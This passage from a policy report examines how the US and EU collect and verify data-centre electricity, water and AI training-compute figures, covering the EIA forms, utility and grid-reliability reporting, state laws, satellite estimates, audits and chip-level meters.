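Server capacity came closest to measuring AI, but the Commission's researchers acknowledge that it may not capture GPU servers' performance. The database had one field for all servers, although the tests for ordinary processors and GPUs use different units, so their results cannot be added together. The Uptime Institute suggested separate fields, with GPU capacity given in trillions of operations per second. The labels would not provide this data either, since the institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical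 issues* (2026) found that the draft regulation did not address the efficiency of computing equipment.

Any cluster large enough to train a leading model is far above the 500 kW threshold, which is roughly the power that 400 H100 chips need once their servers are included. But a site that uses 500 kW for AI chips and one that uses 500 kW for a bank's payment system could have identical entries in the database.

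## What is the United States collecting from data centres?

The United States has no national counterpart to the European database yet. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. A Harvard-led study published in November 2026 estimated 82 TWh for the year to April 2025, but it covered only 403 "hyperscale" sites, the very large ones that cloud companies use. WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia’s data centers use* (2026) reports that the researchers used satellite images and industry research to find the sites. They then calculated theoretical electricity use from each site's power capacity, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. The result therefore depends on how busy they assumed the servers were.

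Estimates for Virginia differ widely. The study's 142 sites there used 21.4 TWh, or 15.5 percent of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion Energy, the state's largest supplier, estimated that data centres bought 28 percent of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. Both figures may be right, because the study left out smaller sites, Dominion does not supply the whole state and the years differ. Federal statistics cannot resolve the difference, because utilities report their sales to the EIA under only four headings: residential, commercial, industrial and transportation.

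### The EIA's pilots

On 25 March 2026 the EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies, in Texas, in Washington state, and in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies that operated data centres in these regions. It sent web questionnaires to the companies in Texas and Washington state and interviewed those around Washington, DC in person. Each company was to report on at least one site in the region. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling.

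Senators Warren and Hawley sent their request for a compulsory annual survey on the same day. In its reply of 9 April, the EIA (2026) explained that it was running the pilots under a general permission for testing questionnaires, which requires answers to be voluntary. It planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by 30 September. After that, it planned to develop a mandatory national survey. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, presented the mandatory survey as an achievement, although the agency had written only that it "currently" planned to develop one.

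The EIA had reason to move slowly, because a lawsuit had stopped its 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners. But the pilots could not produce reliable totals. A company with 20 sites could report on just one, and if it chose the site itself, it could pick the most efficient. The agency also asked each site only some of the questions, to save operators time. It told the senators that the results would not be official statistics, though it could use them in research reports.

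Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results at the end of November, so outsiders do not know how many of the 196 companies answered or which questions the companies could not answer. That information would be useful now, while the agency is asking for comments on the national form.

### Form EIA-872

The EIA proposed the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey (Form EIA-872) on 27 November. It would cover every American data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, enough to power roughly 800 H100 chips and their servers. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that the definition of a data centre includes separate buildings, clearly marked-off parts of other buildings, and campuses whose buildings share power and cooling.

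| Item | The EIA's estimate or plan |
|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,400, each filing once a year |
| Total work | 12,200 hours, or about 8.7 hours per response |
| Total cost | $1,158,268, or about $827 per response |
| Comments close | 26 January 2027 |
| First survey | 2027, covering the previous year |

The EIA's form should be much easier to complete than the Commerce Department's abandoned compute reports, because operators already have meters, electricity bills and building plans. The department expected those reports to take each of 15 companies about 333 hours a year.

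The Federal Register notice does not make clear whether companies will have to respond, according to Voltgrid News. The April letter and the EIA's powers under its 1974 law suggest that they will. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs federal forms, the agency must normally publish a second notice after the first comment period and get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Companies can legally ignore the form until OMB approves it and gives it a number. The survey is therefore unlikely to begin before the spring.

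The notice does not list the questions either, and describes them only as covering energy consumption and related "physical and operational characteristics". If the EIA keeps the topics from its pilots, it will collect data on on-site generation, PUE and some server characteristics, but not necessarily on water use or the share of electricity that goes to AI.

The expected number of respondents also seems low. The European Commission's researchers estimated that the EU had 2,199 data centres above a threshold half as high as the EIA's, and American data centres together use more than twice as much electricity as European ones. If the EIA expects only 1,400 forms, it may be treating each campus as one site. It may also expect some companies to combine several sites in one response, which would lose local figures unless the form listed the sites separately.

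The EIA intends to repeat the survey every year as part of a move to more frequent statistics. In May the EIA (2026) invited comments on an annual version of its manufacturing energy survey, previously carried out every four years. Annual data centre figures would suit an industry that can build a large site in less than four years. But the first survey will cover only one year's consumption, so the survey will not provide a national growth rate until its second round, in 2028.

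### Electricity sales reported by utilities

Utilities will be a second source of data. The president signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Most of the act concerns permits for energy projects and other construction, but one part will have utilities report separately the electricity they sell to data centres, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), which draws on a fact sheet by Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the act's sponsors.

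The EIA will collect these figures through Form EIA-861, the annual report in which utilities give their sales, revenue and customer numbers for each class of customer. 商傳媒 reports that the act directs the agency to add computing sites to the form. Utilities have filed the form for decades, so this is a smaller change than starting a new survey.

If the EIA treats data centres like the existing customer classes, officials will also be able to calculate the average price they pay. A utility that sold 10 TWh to data centres for $700 million would have charged them an average of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Officials could compare this with the price households paid, but they could not tell from it whether data centres had covered the cost of the grid equipment built for them, because a low price may reflect the lower cost of supplying one large customer at high voltage.

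The act's rules on costs may supply some of the missing information. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the September version of the bill, describes a ban on passing the extra cost of serving a large data centre on to other customers. The ban applies to loads of at least 20 MW, including several smaller sites under common ownership. To comply, a utility has to calculate the cost of serving each of these customers. State and federal regulators could then ask for the calculation, although it is not an annual statistical report.

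The September bill used a different definition for reporting sales, covering customers, or groups of customers at one location, whose main purpose is to house computing equipment. It left out equipment that supports another business. Legal 500 mentions no minimum size for this reporting requirement. Suppose a bank has a 2 MW server floor inside its headquarters. Form EIA-872 could include the floor as a marked-off part of a building, while the utility would probably report its electricity under ordinary commercial sales. The two federal totals would then differ even if everyone answered correctly.

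Utility data would also omit the electricity that data centres generate themselves. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, has counted at least 46 data centres with on-site power and a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts, according to the Institute for Energy Research. Most of that capacity can't be in use yet, since American data centres drew an average of about 20 gigawatts in 2023. But if even a third of it starts operating, utilities' reports will omit a large part of the industry's growth.

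### Reports for grid reliability

Grid operators need figures on individual sites sooner than an annual survey can provide them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, has approved a registry for PJM, the organisation that runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states. According to 商傳媒, utilities must report customers with loads of 50 MW or more to the registry. FERC had largely rejected PJM's wider plan, which would have required new data centres to bring their own power supply or accept being cut off during peak demand.

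The registry should help PJM avoid counting a project twice when its developer applies to several utilities, provided that the utilities identify the developer and the site. PJM could not do this with a national statistical total. However, the registry covers only one region, and a utility can report a site's expected load without knowing what computing will happen there.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which issued the May alert about computing loads, wants binding rules for the sites themselves. Roundtable Weekly, a property industry newsletter, noted in the summer that NERC's planned registration requirements and standards could become the first federal regulations on data centres. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The proposal covers computing loads of at least 50 MW that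 connect at 100 kilovolts or more, so a 60 MW site that connects at a lower voltage would fall outside it. FERC has to approve the standards before they become binding.

On 18 June, FERC also ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones, and all six have now filed proposals. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) lists size thresholds, deposits and public reporting of costs among the tools the proposals share. Deposits affect data quality as well as cost, because developers that have to put money down are less likely to file speculative requests that inflate demand forecasts. The proposals differ by region and do not cover the main Texas grid, which FERC mostly does not regulate.

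### Bills that would ask for more

Several bills would expand data collection on the environmental effects of data centres, but none is law. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 would require an annual report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from every site, or connected group of sites, that houses AI equipment and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the reports would cover the "full range of environmental impacts" and the EPA would publish them, except for confidential business information. A 2024 version would have set up a voluntary reporting system.

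The bill's enforcement provisions are mild. The EPA would first ask a site that failed to report to correct the problem, and could fine it only if the report was still missing six months after the due date. The bill does not set the amount of the fine or authorise extra money for the agency. It leaves the details of measurement to a group that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would convene. Without those details, two operators could both report their full environmental impact but count different things, as happened with the energy of chatbot queries.

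The Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act, which Senator Richard Durbin introduced in March, is more specific. According to PolicyRisk's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*, it would apply to any site with peak demand of at least 25 MW, whether or not it runs AI. Operators would report monthly energy and water use, PUE, WUE and five-year projections. States would collect the reports and send anonymous totals to the federal government. Operators in states with no collection programme would report directly to federal agencies.

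Monthly figures would improve on the European scheme's annual totals, which can hide seasonal peaks. A data centre that cools by evaporation may use most of its water in a few hot months, when rivers are low. Water is managed mostly by states, so it would make sense for them to collect the water data, but each might design its own form. A company with sites in ten states could then have to measure the same thing in ten ways.

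Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would require public reports on energy, water and backup power, and change the tax treatment of AI data centres. PolicyRisk's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* explains that a site counts as an AI data centre if it contains at least one GPU and uses at least 20 percent of its capacity to develop or run AI. Almost every modern site would pass the GPU test, so classification depends on the 20 percent threshold. The bill would need to define whether capacity means power, chips or floor space. Colocation owners would also have to find out what their tenants do, which European owners have struggled with.

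The Clean Cloud Act, a House bill from November 2025, would collect reports from both data centre owners and the utilities that supply them, according to Congress.wiki. It would also charge fees for emissions above a limit that falls each year. The fees would give companies a financial reason to report low figures, which a purely statistical survey would not.

### What the thresholds measure

The main schemes use different thresholds and also measure size in different ways.

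| Scheme | Who reports | Smallest site covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 | Data centres | 1 MW of IT design capacity | Proposed |
| Form EIA-861 changes | Utilities | No minimum described in the September bill | Act signed, form not yet changed |
| PJM registry | Utilities | 50 MW load | FERC has approved it |
| NERC standards | Data centres | 50 MW load at 100 kilovolts or more | Awaiting FERC |
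| Water and Energy Transparency Act | Data centres | 25 MW peak demand | Bill |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | AI data centres | Above 50 MW peak load or rated capacity | Bill |

A site with 45 MW of IT capacity and a PUE of 1.2 draws 54 MW at full load, so it would meet a 50 MW threshold based on total load but not one based on IT capacity. The owner could also connect the site in stages and stay below 50 MW for several years. The September version of the new act addresses staged connection by counting the size a project can reasonably be expected to reach. The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026), a bill about how data centres get their power, goes further and covers companies that plan a site of 20 MW or more within five years.

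A 50 MW threshold is low enough to track the largest AI clusters. That much IT capacity can power about 40,000 H100s, well below the roughly 101,000 a cluster would have needed to fall under the 2024 Commerce proposal. The threshold is much less suitable for measuring total electricity consumption. Ten unconnected 40 MW sites could together use about 2.9 TWh a year, assuming the same load and PUE as the example site, but none would have to report under the AI Environmental Impacts Act. A 25 MW threshold would cover all ten.

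The EIA's 1 MW threshold would capture nearly all of the industry's electricity use. Half the sites that reported in the first European round had less than 1.3 MW of IT capacity, and together they used a small part of the total electricity. Excluding the smallest sites therefore spares many companies the work of reporting, with little loss of energy data.

### State laws

States have mostly asked about planned sites or about water. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new electricity customers of 75 MW or more to tell the utility whether they are making similar requests elsewhere in the state and to describe their backup generators. The first requirement helps the grid operator discount projects that appear in several queues. Neither requirement gives the state an annual record of what a site uses once it opens. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water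 usage* (2026) reports that Texas is also finishing a one-off audit of data centres' energy and water use.

Minnesota collects some data on data centres' water use through its ordinary water law. Anyone who takes more than 10,000 gallons a day, or a million gallons a year, from a river, lake or well needs a permit and must report the volume every year. This covers a data centre with its own well, but one that buys water from a city appears only as part of the city's total. The state's 2025 data centre law adds an early review of water supplies for very large projects.

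In 2025, California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 93, which would have required data centres to give their water supplier an estimate of their water use before opening and report their actual use when renewing a business licence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules on the industry before understanding their effects. Had it become law, suppliers would have received the figures, but the state would not necessarily have had a total.

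### Who should report: the site, the utility or the company?

Each possible reporter can measure something that the others can't.

| Reporter | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner or operator | Covers on-site power, cooling and water in a known place | May not know what tenants' servers do |
| Utility | Already has the meter readings and files annual reports | Cannot see on-site power or efficiency, and may misclassify customers |
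| Company using the computers | Can separate AI from other work and training from inference | May lack energy data for rented machines |

For the example site with its own gas turbines, the utility would report 536 GWh a year and the owner 736 GWh. A developer that rented 40 percent of the computing would account for about 245 GWh, or 294 GWh with its share of cooling and other overhead. Each figure is accurate, but adding them would count the same electricity more than once.

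Utilities are the best starting point for collecting data to plan the grid, because there are far fewer utilities than customers and they know about a new site before it opens. Data on water and total energy use has to come from the sites.

Neither the new EIA form nor the new act appears to require reports from the companies that use the computing, which is the largest gap for anyone who wants to follow AI. A developer could rent space in 15 buildings in eight states and double its electricity use in a year without being named in any of the reports. A supplementary annual form would fill this gap by requiring large users to report the chip-hours and energy they used at each site. With a threshold of 20 or 25 MW across all of a company's sites, it would probably apply to only a few dozen companies.

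Such a form would raise the same double-counting problem as chip reports, so each company would have to state its role at the site. The EIA could avoid much of this problem by giving every site a number and asking all three kinds of reporter to use it. Assigning the numbers before the first survey would be best, since changing them later would make it harder to compare one year with the next.

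## How can a government check that the reports are true?

Officials can compare figures from owners, utilities and tenants if all of them use the same site numbers. That only helps if some of the figures come from someone other than the company under review, and governments have almost no independent figures for training compute. In April 2026 Ansari found that the US, the EU and the UK had all relied on compute figures that companies reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run.

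### Errors, selective reports and concealment

Companies can also file false reports by mistake. Chip data sheets are easy to misread, as Epoch AI explains in notes on its own methods. Nvidia usually quotes speeds that assume the chip can skip many zeros in the data, which are double the speeds that apply to most real work. Product names are confusing too. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and a GB200 NVL72 server contains 72. A company that reports "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs, but someone reading it literally could count 100,000 or 3.6 million. Simple automatic limits on reported values would catch the largest of these errors, and would have caught the impossible energy figures in the European database.

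Selective reporting is harder to spot than false figures because every number in the report may be correct. A company might describe only its most efficient site, or count a model's final training run and leave out later reinforcement learning. Governments can make such omissions more difficult by requiring categories that add up to a complete total.

A company can conceal information by leaving out a site, a cluster or a training run, or by giving a figure that it knows is wrong. Better forms do not prevent this, so officials need evidence that the company does not control, though each kind of evidence has gaps.

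| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Do governments use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales against reported holdings | Purchases a company did not report | Smuggled chips, unrecorded resales | Partly, through export reports |
| Utility meters | False electricity totals | On-site power, and what the computers did | Utilities have the readings; separate US reporting is planned |
| Satellite images and permits | Large undeclared sites, wrong capacity figures | Small sites, and who uses the chips | Mostly researchers and private firms |
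| Financial audit | False spending or revenue | Numbers of chips and operations | Yes, for listed companies |
| Inspection | Missing or undeclared chips at a known site | What the chips did before the visit | Occasionally, for exports |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate falsehoods, mislabelled work | Whatever staff do not know or will not reveal | Some legal channels exist |
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours sold to each customer | Developers' own machines, use of other providers | Not routinely |
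| Secure meters inside chips | Operations performed | Every chip without the meter | No |

### Comparing records from different businesses

If chip makers report selling 60,000 chips to a cloud provider and the provider reports holding 45,000, the missing 15,000 may be in a warehouse, with a new owner or in an undeclared building. The comparison does not show which, but it gives officials a specific question to ask. Officials also have to allow for delivery times. Epoch AI assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale, so the chips installed in one quarter should match the previous quarter's sales more closely than sales in the same quarter.

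Checking a company's report against its suppliers' records works best when the suppliers are separate businesses, because a false report would then have to match records that another company keeps for its own reasons. It works less well for Google, which designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centers and develops its own models. Officials would have to check Google's reports against records from the factories that make its chips and the utilities that supply its sites.

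Billing records could link chips to training runs, and Ansari rates them as usable now. Software can also guess what kind of work a cluster is doing from its power draw and network traffic. In one test, classifiers recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but the operators were not trying to disguise it. Nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who try to disguise their training, and its accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

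### From megawatts to training compute

A site's electrical capacity limits how many chips it can run, and the number of chips limits how much training it can do. Officials can therefore work out a maximum without asking the developer anything. Take the example site with 100 MW of IT capacity and suppose that it contains only AI servers. Epoch AI's formula is

chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14)

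The 1.14 accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, and an eight-chip B200 server up to about 14.3. Most leading developers train in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI, so the table uses 8-bit speeds. The training compute figures use the standard hardware formula and a 90-day run.

| | All H100s | All B200s |
|---|---|---|
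| Power per chip, including all overheads | 1.45 kW | 2.04 kW |
| Chips the site can run | 69,000 | 49,000 |
| Combined peak speed (FLOP/s) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2.2 × 10^20 |
| Training compute at 20% utilisation (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| Training compute at 60% utilisation (FLOP) | 6.4 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| Theoretical maximum, at 100% (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^27 |

If officials know the capacity but not the type of chip or the utilisation, the likely range is 2.1 × 10^26 to 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP, a factor of about five. If the 100 MW figure is an estimate from satellite images that could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way, the range widens to 1.5 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27, a factor of nine to ten. A metered power figure would remove the error in capacity, and sales records would identify the type of chip. The threefold uncertainty about utilisation would remain, because only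 the developer's logs record utilisation.

The maximum also goes out of date as chips improve. OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity in gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the figures into H100 equivalents. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts, or 103,000 H100 equivalents, at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts, or 1.74 million H100 equivalents, two years later. Each megawatt supported about 500 H100 equivalents in 2023 and about 900 in 2025. An official still using the 2023 ratio at the end of 2025 would have missed almost half of OpenAI's computing power.

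Knowing the most computing a site could do can only reveal reports that are too high, but a developer trying to avoid a threshold would report too little. A report of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is compatible with the example site, since the developer may have used a tenth of the chips or trained for a week. To catch underreporting, officials need the developer to account for all of its computing. The 69,000 H100s would provide about 149 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the reported training run used 20 million, the developer would have to explain the other 129 million. It could not plausibly say that the chips were idle if the site's metered electricity use was high.

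Smaller training runs are much harder to detect physically. At 40 percent utilisation, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 24 MW of H100 servers and their supporting equipment, and a run at the EU threshold of 10^25 needs about 2.4 MW. Thousands of buildings use that much electricity. Checks on physical infrastructure therefore work better for tracking the largest companies' total capacity than for enforcing the EU's threshold for individual models.

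### Meters and accounts

An electricity meter is the best single check on a site's energy report, because the utility reads it and has a commercial reason to read it accurately. Officials can compare the utility's figure with the grid purchases the site reported, then ask for fuel bills to check any power generated on site.

Meters provide much weaker evidence of what the computers did. Ansari notes that training produces a distinctive, sustained high load, but climate simulation and financial modelling can produce one too, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Training BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in the example site's 84 MW load.

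Financial auditors check that a developer paid its cloud bills, but they do not count chips or operations. Even so, audited spending gives a rough check on compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, that would pay for 4.5 billion hours, or about 1.03 million H100s running throughout the six months. Before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, Epoch AI published an estimate that the company used the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in December 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The two figures agree reasonably well, but the first depends on the assumed price. At $1.50 an hour, the same spending would pay for 1.37 million chips, and at $3, only 690,000.

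### What satellites and permits reveal

Epoch AI's database of data centres shows how much outsiders can learn without compulsory reports. Its researchers find sites through news, permits and satellite images, then count the cooling units outside the buildings. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 MW.

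Estimates for other sites are less certain. Where Epoch AI had a reference figure for computing power, such as one derived from a known number of chips, its cooling-based estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. It expects 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, it tuned its model partly on those same reference figures, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar designs. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external cooling, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

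Permits help narrow the range of estimates for a site's power demand. An air quality permit usually lists the site's backup generators, whose combined output often matches its peak demand, though less reliably at the newest and largest sites. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six sources that put each building's total power between 139 and 190 MW, and settled on an estimate of 147 MW.

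On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Many sites under 100 MW are missing. Images also do not show who uses the chips, which matters because deals between developers and cloud providers are often secret.

A government with compulsory reports could make this method more accurate. It could compare satellite estimates with metered figures at several hundred sites, correct the model for each type of cooling, and then apply it to sites that had not reported. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* names a commercial firm, SemiAnalysis, that already sells access to a model based on satellite images.

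### What the Harvard study could and could not measure

The Harvard-led estimate of 82 TWh for American hyperscale sites is the most detailed recent attempt to measure their electricity use without operators' reports. The researchers began with 675 sites from a commercial data provider and kept the 403 for which they could establish the floor area, using satellite images and maps. The provider had power capacities for 397 of these, and a statistical model filled in the other six. The average was 39.9 MW, including cooling. The calculation was then

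403 sites × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.58 = about 82 TWh

The 0.58 is the assumed average load as a share of capacity. Loads of 0.48 and 0.70 give 68 and 99 TWh, the study's published range. The whole range therefore comes from uncertainty about how busy the sites were, which readings from their electricity meters would have removed.

That range does not account for the 272 sites that the researchers left out. The June preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), compares its total with a figure of about 120 TWh for all American hyperscale sites, derived from International Energy Agency estimates. Its total covers between 56 and 82 percent of that figure. Guidi told Connecticut Public that the result was "just providing a floor estimate" (*Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought,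 Harvard study finds*, 2026). The preprint does not call it a lower bound, because the assumed load could be too high.

The study also cannot separate AI from other computing, and its data stop in April 2025. According to CBS News, more than twice as many large sites now operate. The emissions estimate assumes that each site uses its region's average mix of grid power, so it misses on-site gas turbines.

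The emissions figures changed a great deal between the preprint and the final paper, although the electricity estimate did not. The preprint attributed about 45 million tonnes of CO2 to the sites and found their power 48 percent more carbon-intensive than the national average. The version in *Nature Sustainability* gives 25.7 million tonnes and an intensity about 10 percent below the average, according to New Atlas' *US data centers are burning through as much electricity as entire states*. The preprint seems to have applied the emission rate of fuel-burning power stations to all the electricity. For PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia, it used 535 grams per kilowatt-hour and put the fossil share at 60 percent. Sixty percent of 535 is 321, close to the published version's figure of 325 grams for Virginia, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering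 82 Terawatts of electricity*. Outside estimates need checking too, and the researchers described their method openly enough for others to follow it.

### How well outsiders can estimate each company's compute

Epoch AI also estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. It combines developers' disclosures about power, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own work on data centres. The figures below are for December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents.

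| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1.3 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, it was unusual among AI developers in owning most of the chips it used. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have the widest intervals, because outsiders do not know how Google and Meta divide their chips among these labs, cloud customers and other products. Requiring Google and Meta to report that division would add more to public knowledge than requiring them to report how many chips they own.

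These estimates are not fully independent of the companies. The estimate for OpenAI relies largely on power figures that OpenAI chose to publish, so a government could not use it to detect a false disclosure by OpenAI. Ownership data has a similar weakness. Epoch AI relied partly on company statements and analysts' research to calculate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It cannot identify the owners of a significant minority of the chips.

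Outside estimates are already good enough to show that OpenAI's compute grew roughly 17-fold in two years. But it would be hard to use them to confirm a 30 percent rise in a year at Google DeepMind, because their uncertainty is several times larger than the change.

### Inspection and whistleblowers

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready various ways of monitoring AI are for use. It gives its highest rating, meaning that there is no technical obstacle, to periodic data centre inspections and to tracking chips through manufacturers' shipments. It gives its lowest rating to locating chips by secure hardware.

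Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. If 5 percent of the chips on a company's list were missing, checking 60 serial numbers chosen at random from the list would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Sampling from the list cannot reveal chips that the company left off it, so inspectors also have to choose racks on the data centre floor and look for those chips' serial numbers in the records. Even a complete count shows only what was there on the day, so inspectors also need meter readings and job logs for the rest of the year.

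Whistleblowers can reveal things that no physical check will find, such as an instruction to label research as customer service. Barnett and colleagues rate protected channels for whistleblowers as ready to use, and the European Commission's AI Office has had one since November 2025. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act. But the act doesn't require companies to report compute or electricity use, so it would not normally protect an employee who exposed false figures in such a report. Any new reporting law would need its own whistleblower protection, and officials could not count on anyone coming forward.

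### Records made by the chips themselves

Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips. Engineers use them to find faults and improve performance. A regulator could ask for the readings and use measured utilisation instead of an assumed figure. However, firmware can access the counters, and Nvidia did not design them to resist tampering by the chips' owner. Ansari considers them suitable for domestic regulation where providers cooperate, but the weakest option where they don't.

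Researchers have proposed two stronger designs. One would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each allowing a fixed amount of computing before it needs a new licence. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion. Disabling so many blocks would be hard, but each one is physically exposed. The other design would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure to monitor all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip. This processor would be easier to protect, but an attacker who defeated it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip.

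Neither exists as a working product. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips would have the feature. If a law passed in 2027, useful readings might therefore start some time between 2032 and 2035, and older chips would still have no meter. Ansari argues that the goal should be hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. Nuclear inspectors apply the same standard to their seals and cameras.

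### Who would do the checking

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. This is a step towards independent checking, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety", which does not include checking resource figures.

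In the accord they signed with President Trump in September, the companies promised internal controls on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the auditor is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". That wording doesn't cover compute, electricity, water or revenue. An auditor might look at training logs to test a safety control, but would have no duty to confirm the total compute used.

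The audits would also be hard to compare. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Each company will choose its own auditor. The accord is voluntary, but the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law. If Congress did so, it could have the auditors check resource figures too, with modest extra work, since they would already have access to the company. Nvidia's inclusion would then be especially useful, because its sales records could be used to check almost every other company's chip holdings.

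A public body is better placed than a private auditor to check energy data. The 1974 law behind the EIA's surveys also authorises officials to inspect business premises and copy records to verify energy information. Compute reports are harder to check because few officials know how to read a training log. Barnett and colleagues suggest placing audit teams inside AI developers, like the compliance monitors that work inside some banks, but they rate this as needing significant effort before it would be practical. In the EU, the AI Office can already demand a developer's documents, so it could ask for the cloud invoices and job records behind a reported compute figure without waiting for new hardware.

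## Who may see the data, and what legal limits apply?

Outsiders such as Epoch AI and the Harvard researchers had to estimate figures that companies already hold. Whether a reporting law would spare them that work depends on who may see the reports, and governments have roughly four options.

| Who sees the data | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | Training compute that developers give the EU's AI Office | Nobody outside can spot errors |
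| Several agencies | Business data that the US Census Bureau shares with two other statistical agencies | Companies may fear that answers will reach enforcement officials |
| Everyone, as totals | The EU's data centre dashboard | Totals hide individual sites |
| Everyone, by site or company | Data centre forms that the Netherlands put online | Companies may refuse to report |

### What companies want to keep secret

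A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Some resource data fits this description. If a competitor learned that a site's computers could draw 100 MW, it could estimate that the site had enough power for roughly 49,000 to 69,000 recent Nvidia chips. Hourly readings might also show when a training run began and ended. But in a colocation building with fifty tenants, the site's total electricity use reveals little about any one of them.

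Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Texas legislators in June 2026 that companies "must protect proprietary, confidential, and competitive information", as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. He suggested that agencies could combine companies' answers and remove names.

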